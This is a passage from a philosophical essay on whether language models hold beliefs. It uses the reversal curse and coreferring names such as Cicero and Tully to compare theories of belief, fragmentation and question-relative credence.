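| Possible worlds | Same proposition | Same proposition, but the person may not know what the name refers to | Premise 1 is false, because assent also depends on beliefs about words |
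| Sententialists | Different sentence, though usually an equivalent one | Different sentence | Human beliefs also attach to sentences |

According to premise 1, learning a fact from one sentence should make equivalent sentences more likely. Russellians and possible-worlds theorists accept premise 2 for names, but they can accept premise 1 only if it allows for someone not knowing that the names corefer. Otherwise the premise would imply that the student who doubts "Tully was an orator" has no credence about Cicero. The argument from names therefore fails on all four accounts, at least for a model that has not learned that the names corefer.

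If belief is a relation to sentences, as sententialism holds, then showing that a model's probabilities attach to sentences does not show that they differ from human beliefs in this respect. But a sententialist still has to explain why a person who accepts "A is B" should also accept "B is A", and can criticise a model that does not make this connection. The reversal curse is still evidence of a failure on all four accounts.

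### A model that affirms the identity

The defence of the model works only if the model lacks the information that the two names refer to the same person. If it answers that Jack Back is David Guetta and that Guetta is a DJ, but also that Jack Back is not a DJ, it is no longer like Pierre, because it has the information he lacked.

How far apart may the credences be? Let $G$ be the claim that Guetta is a DJ, $J$ the claim that Jack Back is a DJ, and $I$ the claim that they are the same person. If $I$ is true, $G$ and $J$ are either both true or both false. They can differ only if $I$ is false, so coherent credences must satisfy

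$$|P(G) - P(J)| \le 1 - P(I)$$

Someone with a credence of 0.5 in the identity can have a credence of 0.9 in $G$ and 0.4 in $J$. If their credence in the identity rises to 0.95 while their credence in $G$ stays at 0.9, their credence in $J$ must be at least 0.85. A sentence and its reversal must always have the same credence, because there is no identity to discover. Russellians can use the same rule if they read the numbers as credences under guises.

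Comparing a model's answers under two names is a fairer test if it takes into account whether the model knows that the names corefer. By this test, Pythia-12B's mistakes are mostly excusable, since it could barely distinguish the true identities from the false ones that Nishida and colleagues asked about. Evidence about drug names is more suggestive, because models seem to connect brand and generic names but do worse on medical questions when one replaces the other. However, these results come from separate studies, and a fair test would ask the same model about both the identity and the fact.

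If a model fails this test, its failure is harder to excuse on either account. On Frege's account, the model believes one proposition and the identity but does not draw the obvious conclusion. Russellians can still say that it believes the fact under one guise, but they can no longer excuse its denial under the other by saying that it doesn't know both guises present the same man. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer raised a related objection to the Russellian account of human beliefs. Most readers of the Superman stories know that Superman is Clark Kent, yet they think that Lois believes Superman is strong and doesn't believe Clark Kent is. On the simplest Russellian view, these readers believe a proposition and its negation, and ignorance of the identity can't explain why this is rational.

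An outright denial is also different from failing to produce the answer. A model may affirm the identity when a question mentions both names, but not retrieve it when asked only what Jack Back does for a living. Researchers could test this by adding "Jack Back is David Guetta" to the prompt. If the model then outputs "DJ", it can use the identity when the prompt supplies it, and the original error was probably a failure to recall it. If the model still outputs "actor" but answers correctly about Guetta, it has failed to combine the identity with a fact that it can retrieve separately. People also fail to use things they know, and some philosophers describe this as divided belief.

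### When coreferring expressions are not interchangeable

A competent speaker has to know when to swap coreferring names and when not to. If Superman is strong, so is Clark Kent. But if Lois believes that Superman is strong, it does not follow, on most people's understanding, that she believes that Clark Kent is strong. Linguists call contexts like "Lois believes that …" referentially opaque.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether models can learn languages in which meaning depends on context. They call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same meaning wherever it occurs, as in ordinary propositional logic. They trained two models from scratch on equations between logical formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T is true and F is false. One model predicted the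 next symbol, and the other restored hidden symbols. When completing formulas they had not seen in training, the models gave the correct truth value a higher probability than the incorrect one 97.0% and 95.4% of the time.

Then they changed the language so that "¬T" in one part of a formula turned every T in the neighbouring part into F. The next-symbol model still chose correctly 91.1% of the time on average, though its results varied a lot between tests. The other model fell to 50.4%, which is chance level. Meanings that depend on context were therefore harder to learn, but not always impossible. The artificial language contains no names, so this experiment is only indirectly relevant to Cicero and Tully.

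The training data also mattered. Wu and colleagues used a simple classifier to test whether the next-symbol model's internal states showed which formulas were equivalent. The classifier was right 50.5% of the time when the training data contained each equation $a = b$ in only one order, and 50.3% when the data also contained the reversed equation, $b = a$. Adding the trivial equations $a = a$ and $b = b$ instead of the reversed one raised accuracy to 92.7%, and adding all three raised it to 98.8%. The trivial equations resemble the sentences in Ma and colleagues' identity bridge. Ordinary text rarely contains such statements, as Wu and colleagues point out with the example "Corgis are Corgis".

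They also proved that a language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts. If two expressions meant the same everywhere, swapping them could never change what a sentence means. They then tested English, using GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, which are now very old models, and collected pairs of sentences. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space.

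A classifier trained on the models' representations separated the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it could do so just by detecting verbs like "wants". The researchers then put both kinds of verb in every sentence, so the classifier had to tell which verb governed the changed expression. Its accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, and it mostly erred by treating sentences as equivalent when they were not. A model that knows a fact about Guetta but not about Jack Back makes the opposite error, because it fails to treat two names as interchangeable when they are.

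The experiment used only pairs whose identity the models could predict, so the result is probably not due to ignorance of the identities. But the experiment concerns how models represent reports of other people's attitudes, and a model could be bad at this even if its own knowledge carried over perfectly from one name to another. The pairs also consisted of a name and a description instead of two names. That makes the right answers less controversial, since even Kripke accepts that descriptions are not interchangeable in belief reports. A simple classifier may also miss information that the model can use.

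### Whether a model's names refer

All of this assumes that "Cicero" refers to Cicero when a language model produces it. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system with access only to linguistic forms can't learn how those forms relate to things in the world. Wu and colleagues' results with logic count against a strong version of this claim, since their models learned to evaluate formulas from equations alone. But truth values in an artificial language are very different from people like Cicero.

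Kripke's theory of names is more favourable to models. On his view, a speaker can refer to Cicero without being able to identify him, because the name has passed from person to person in a chain that leads back to him. A model that learned the name from human writing might belong to such a chain. But Kripke also says that a learner must intend to use the name for the same thing as the community does, and it is unclear whether a model has such intentions. If its names do not refer, its sentences express no propositions about Cicero, whichever name it uses. This would support the string-bound reading even without evidence from reversals or changed names.

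## Whether a belief can be held but reached only by some questions

A model that fails when a question uses a new name may not know that the two names corefer. That can't explain why a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Premise 1 implies that a credence in the fact that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother would show in both answers. But people also fail to answer questions when they have all the information they need. If they believe the relevant facts anyway, premise 1 sets a stricter standard for models than for people.

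### Divided beliefs

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis describes a time when his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. His case is a counterexample to the way philosophers often treat a person's beliefs, as a single picture of the world that guides everything the person does. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he never believed the conjunction of the three, because no fragment contained them all. Once the fragments came together, he concluded that both the street and the railway run roughly northeast–southwest.

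Stalnaker (1984), in *Inquiry*, also holds that a person can be in several belief states at once and believes whatever at least one of them entails. He thinks propositions are sets of possible worlds, which implies that a person with only one belief state would believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A person with several belief states can overlook a consequence, because one premise can be in one state and another premise in another, and the person may never put them together.

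Divided belief explains failures with names better than failures with reversals. To conclude that Jack Back is a DJ, a model has to combine two premises, that Jack Back is David Guetta and that Guetta is a DJ, which could be in different fragments. A reversal has only one premise, and Lewis points out that an inference from one premise can't mix fragments. He is also inclined to think that each fragment contains all the logical consequences of its contents. If so, a fragment that contains the fact about Cruise's mother also contains the fact about Pfeiffer's son. Divided belief can then explain the failed reversal only if the reverse question activates a fragment that lacks the fact. To say whether it does, we need an account of which questions give access to which information.

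### Information for a task

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) offer a way to describe beliefs that only some questions can reach. They explain that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which had the same listings as ordinary phone books but were sorted by number, so a hacker could quickly find the name behind a number.

Elga and Rayo think human memory works similarly. Many people find it hard to think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have thought they knew that already. Elga and Rayo conclude that solving the puzzle makes information people already had available for a new task, rather than giving them new information.

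Their other example is a reversal failure in a human being, though an invented one. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he scratches his head and mutters that he knows this. Does he believe that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden? A simple yes suggests that he can answer both questions, and a simple no suggests that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe his state with an "access table", which lists the information he can use immediately for each task. A table for GPT-4 and the Cruise family might look like this:

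| Task | Information available to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Name Tom Cruise's mother | Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son | None |
| Name Pfeiffer's son when the prompt states who Cruise's mother is | Pfeiffer's son is Cruise |
| Say whether Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother | Unknown |
| Name Pfeiffer's son after thinking | Unknown |

The first two rows come from Berglund and colleagues' example, and the third comes from their finding that GPT-4 can reverse facts in its prompt. They report no results for the other two rows.

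An access table explains little if its rows are too narrow, because it then only lists behaviour. Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to account for what someone does but broad enough to describe it systematically. The readings of the reversal curse differ over how broad a language model's rows are. If every prompt needs its own row, the table is just a list of string probabilities, as the string-bound reading implies. If a single row covers every question about a fact, premise 1 is true. The cue-bound reading needs one row for each name or direction, and this fits the results on invented celebrities best, since GPT-3 could handle new wordings but not the reverse order.

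But an access table doesn't specify how a system stores its information. Elga and Rayo intend this, so that creatures with very different brains can have the same table. A model that stores a single fact but fails to retrieve it when asked the reverse question could have the same first two rows as a model that has no entry for the reverse direction.

It is also unclear how much of a table someone has to fill in to count as believing something. For Stalnaker, one belief state is enough. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding rule for tables, on which a person believes whatever is available for at least one task. Following Schwitzgebel, they would ascribe a belief if the table predicts enough of the behaviour people regard as typical of that belief. Jack probably meets this standard, since he would recognise the name and could send a letter to the right door. A model that answers only forward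 questions is harder to classify. It can name the mother when the question is worded in many different ways, but naming the son is one of the first things we would expect from someone who knows who the mother is.

Fragments may not be the right explanation of the "dreamt" puzzle. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from the view that access is limited by how people process what they represent. Someone looking for a word that ends in "mt" may have their whole vocabulary available but need to search it. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly thinks that fragments are a crude simplification, though he finds them more promising than the idea that people who overlook a consequence are taking an impossible situation seriously. The difference could matter for models, because more time should help if the problem is a slow search but may not help if the question activates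 the wrong fragment.

### Beliefs as answers

Yalcin (2018) proposes in *Belief As Question-Sensitive* that people have beliefs only relative to questions. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. For example, William III of England may have believed in 1700 that he would not fight a war with France. That belief entails that he would not fight a nuclear war with France, but he can't have had a view about that, because he did not distinguish nuclear wars from other wars.

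Forward and reverse questions also divide the possibilities differently. Suppose there are only two women, Pfeiffer and Smith, and two boys, Cruise and Jones, and each boy is the son of one of the women. There are four possibilities:

1. Pfeiffer is the mother of both boys.
2. Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, and Smith is Jones's.
3. Smith is Cruise's mother, and Pfeiffer is Jones's.
4. Smith is the mother of both boys.

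"Who is Cruise's mother?" and "Who are Pfeiffer's sons?" divide them as follows:

$$\text{forward: } \{1,2\},\ \{3,4\} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \{1\},\ \{2\},\ \{3\},\ \{4\}$$

The proposition that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother is true in possibilities 1 and 2. It answers the forward question completely but the reverse question only in part, because it leaves open whether Jones is also Pfeiffer's son. So believing the proposition as an answer to one question differs from believing it as an answer to the other, even if a proposition is just a set of possible worlds.

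In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) develops this into a theory of how beliefs guide choices. In his main example, Juliet finds a note with a smudged phone number, recognises the last four digits, 6300, as Romeo's, and goes to see him. Later, in a phone booth, she can't remember how his number ends. According to Hoek, a belief guides people only when they face the question it answers. Juliet has an answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?" but none to "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?"

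He finds support for this in the way emphasis can change what people mean when they say that someone knows something. "GPT-4 knows that Cruise's mother is *Pfeiffer*" sounds true, but "GPT-4 knows that *Cruise's* mother is Pfeiffer" suggests that it could identify whose mother Pfeiffer is.

Hoek prefers his theory to access tables because the conditions in a table don't have to be related to what the belief is about. Beliefs could then come and go unpredictably. If someone calmly drinks a cup of tea, we infer that they don't believe it is poisoned. This would be a poor inference if people often failed to act on their beliefs.

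Kipper (2024), in *Idle Questions*, objects that Hoek's account ties action too rigidly to belief. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, add that theories of this type avoid some of the problems about overlooked consequences but face similar ones. Language models illustrate the objection about rigidity, since a model may fail a reverse question when it has to answer at once but get the same question right after thinking. An access table can record this difference by giving thinking its own row. Hoek could reply that the model forms a new belief while it thinks, but that belief would normally disappear at the end of the conversation, because thinking doesn't change the model's weights.

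### Backward recall in people and monkeys

Direction matters to human memory too. People find lists harder to recall backwards, and in a study by Li and Lewandowsky, which Berglund and colleagues cite, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall. This led to the claim that the two directions depend on different mechanisms. If so, the fact that a model uses different mechanisms for the two directions does not prove that it lacks beliefs.

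These experiments are an imperfect comparison, because reciting a list backwards is different from seeing what follows from a fact. Memory for word pairs is a closer comparison. People who have studied a pair such as "oven–cloud" can usually recall either word from the other about equally well. The psychologist Michael Kahana also found that people who recall a particular pair in one direction are very likely to recall it in the other, as if a single association served both. But people see both words while they study and can rehearse them in either order, whereas a left-to-right model has to predict the first word before it has read the second.

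Other primates seem to be more like language models in this respect. Berglund and colleagues cite research indicating that these primates often fail to transfer what they learn in one temporal order to the reverse order. The title of that work, by van Kerkoerle and colleagues, raises the possibility that reversible symbols are unique to the human brain. It would be strange to conclude from this alone that monkeys have no beliefs.

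The reversal curse seems to be stronger in language models than in people. When GPT-3 was taught about celebrities with the name first, it learned to go from the name to the description, but when given the description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Nobody seems to have found adults who can reliably say what Daphne Barrington directed but who, when given the film's title, are no more likely to think of her name than any other. Berglund and colleagues did not review the psychology in depth, but they are probably right that human memory shows no effect this stark. People may avoid the problem by mentally reversing facts as they learn them. Lampinen and colleagues had to do this for their model by adding reversed sentences to its training data.

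Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a condition on belief if it requires a credence to show in the answer to every equivalent question, because a person can believe something and fail to produce it when the question is asked in reverse. But a weaker condition still seems right, namely that learning a fact should usually make the correct answer to an equivalent question at least somewhat likelier than a random answer. GPT-5 appears to meet this condition, since it answered most reverse questions about facts it had encoded, but the models trained on invented celebrities do not.

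### Which probability is the credence?

Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.9 when asked whether Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer, but with probability 0.1 when asked whether Pfeiffer's son is Cruise, and otherwise says no. Which number is its credence in the fact? Keeling and Street raise this kind of conflict as an objection to deriving credences from any one wording, but the question has several possible answers.

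The example uses yes-or-no questions because a low probability for an answer to an open question doesn't always show disbelief. When someone asks who lives in 23-H, Jack is unlikely to say "Beatrice Ogden" because he can't produce the name, even though he doesn't think it is probably someone else. A model that gives "Tom Cruise" a low probability may be in a similar position, unless it confidently names another man.

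Hofweber and colleagues' assent formula gives both 0.9 and 0.1 here. They accept that a model's credences in $p$ and not-$p$ might not add up to 1, and they count this against the model's rationality. Getting two values for $p$ is a different problem, because a credence function can have only one. If the two questions express the same proposition, the formula has failed, and if they express different but equivalent propositions, the model is incoherent.

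One could respond that the model has no credence. Hofweber and colleagues come close to saying this about models trained only to predict text. They argue that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas the internal states of such a model are defective only if they contribute to bad predictions. They call such a model "arational", like a toaster, and norms of coherence don't apply to it. A model can acquire beliefs if people reward it for truthful answers, train it on text chosen for being true, or connect it to the world through something like a camera. It is then irrational if its beliefs conflict.

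On this view, GPT-3 violated no norm when it failed to reverse facts about invented celebrities. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned it only by having it predict more text, which does not make truth a goal. GPT-4 is a better candidate for irrationality, because OpenAI also trained it on human feedback.

For models that aim at truth, Hofweber and colleagues defend coherence with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, so that lower scores are better. Let $t$ be 1 if Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother and 0 if she isn't. If the model has credences $a$ and $b$ in the forward and reverse sentences, and $m$ is their average, then

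$$(t-a)^2 + (t-b)^2 = 2(t-m)^2 + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

The last term penalizes disagreement whether or not the claim is true. If the model assigns 0.9 to one sentence and 0.1 to the other, the score is 0.82 in either case. Assigning 0.5 to both would lower it to 0.50, so the model could improve its score without learning anything about the Cruise family.

However, the argument doesn't identify the model's present credence, because any shared value between about 0.36 and 0.64 would do better than 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases. The average also describes the present model poorly. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. If the witness had a credence of 0.5 that the criminal had a beard, we would expect the witness to hesitate, but the witness is confident in both tasks.

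Testing whether models meet these norms is hard because their training text is full of contradictions. A model with inconsistent beliefs may be irrational, or it may have learned inconsistent text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues therefore recommend training models on text whose consistency researchers control. Some of them did this in related work and found that a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. The experiment on invented celebrities avoids this difficulty because its training sentences did not contradict one another, but GPT-3 lacked the goal of truth that could have made its failure irrational.

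A second response is that credence is relative to the question. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo represent a single state of mind with a family of credence functions, one for each choice situation. On this view, the model's credence would be 0.9 relative to the forward question and 0.1 relative to the reverse one, and there would be no further fact about how confident it is. These credences still help explain behaviour, because a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected value according to its credences for the situation it is in.

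Elga and Rayo also assume that obvious consequences become available as someone's attention shifts. Something similar happens if a user asks GPT-4 who Cruise's mother is and then, in the same conversation, who Pfeiffer's son is. The first answer is now in the prompt, so the model can work out the second. But when Lewis noticed that his beliefs about Nassau Street were inconsistent, he corrected them for good. The model starts its next conversation with the same weights and will probably fail again if asked only about Pfeiffer's son.

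A third response takes the credence to be whatever the best cue elicits, on the grounds that a bad question can hide a belief. This gives 0.9 in the example. But the best cue for $p$ may differ from the best cue for not-$p$. If the two credences add up to 1 for each question $c$, then

$$\max_c cr_c(p) + \max_c cr_c(\neg p) = 1 + \left(\max_c cr_c(p) - \min_c cr_c(p)\right)$$

The total is 1.8 here, and it exceeds 1 whenever two questions give different results. Leading questions make this worse, because a model will agree to almost anything given the right prompt. The answer to the best cue doesn't show how confident the model was without it. The best cue is more useful for testing what a model has stored, provided that it doesn't give away the answer or elicit false answers just as easily.

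A model's credence seems most accurately described as relative to the question, as long as the description needs only one credence function for each of a few broad types of question. If every new wording needed its own function, "credence" would just be another name for string probability.

### Whether limited retrieval can be tested

One objection to the limited-retrieval reading is that it can explain away any failure. Norby raises a similar objection in *Against fragmentation* to the theory that people's beliefs are divided into fragments. The theory holds that people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But its only account of what makes a fragment active is that the fragment guides what people do, so the theory amounts to the claim that people act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it.

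People can act in some circumstances as if a claim were true without believing it, so acting that way isn't enough for belief. Norby borrows an example from Stalnaker, in which someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with this to keep the conversation moving. Similarly, a model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, so one prompt that elicits an answer is not enough to establish a belief.

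Norby accepts that memory depends on cues. A person who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given "Sal_". Discoveries about which cues work are not trivial, though Norby thinks they make talk of fragments unnecessary. A defender of limited retrieval can agree and stop appealing to fragments, but then has to predict when a model will retrieve a fact.

Such predictions can count against the limited-retrieval reading as well as for it. Suppose a hint has an 80% chance of working if that reading is right and a 30% chance if the string-bound reading is right. The odds in favour of limited retrieval rise by a factor of about 2.7 (0.8/0.3) if the hint works, and fall to about 29% of what they were (0.2/0.7) if it doesn't. A defender of limited retrieval who would have explained away the failure can't also count the success as evidence.

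If a model can hold a belief that only some questions reach, a hint should help more when the model has learned the fact. Suppose the first letter of a name fits two of the 30 invented celebrities. A model that guesses between them will be right half the time, so only a higher success rate would suggest that it has stored the answer. Researchers could also train a second model on the same names and descriptions, paired differently, and score it on the original pairs. If the hint helps both models equally, it works by narrowing the choice.

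The prediction about recognition depends on what we assume the model has stored. If it has only a forward association, it may recognise the right answer by looking up each option, as the earlier multiple-choice results suggest. If it has a two-way association, it should recognise the answer whichever item came first in training. LLaMA3-8B failed this test on facts it had learned with the description first, which counts against a hidden two-way association in that model.

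Extra thinking should also recover learned facts more often than facts the model never learned. Calderon and colleagues found this for encoded facts, but the models may only have been checking candidates in the forward direction. To rule that out, researchers could block the invented names while the model thinks and allow them only in the final answer. If the model has learned a two-way association, thinking should still help.

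These predictions could all fail. The right name might be no more probable than a random one, hints might help only by narrowing the choice, and thinking might stop helping once the model can't list names. A defender should then accept that the model has no reverse association to retrieve. The forward answers would still need an explanation, and a stored fact that the model can use in one direction would be enough.
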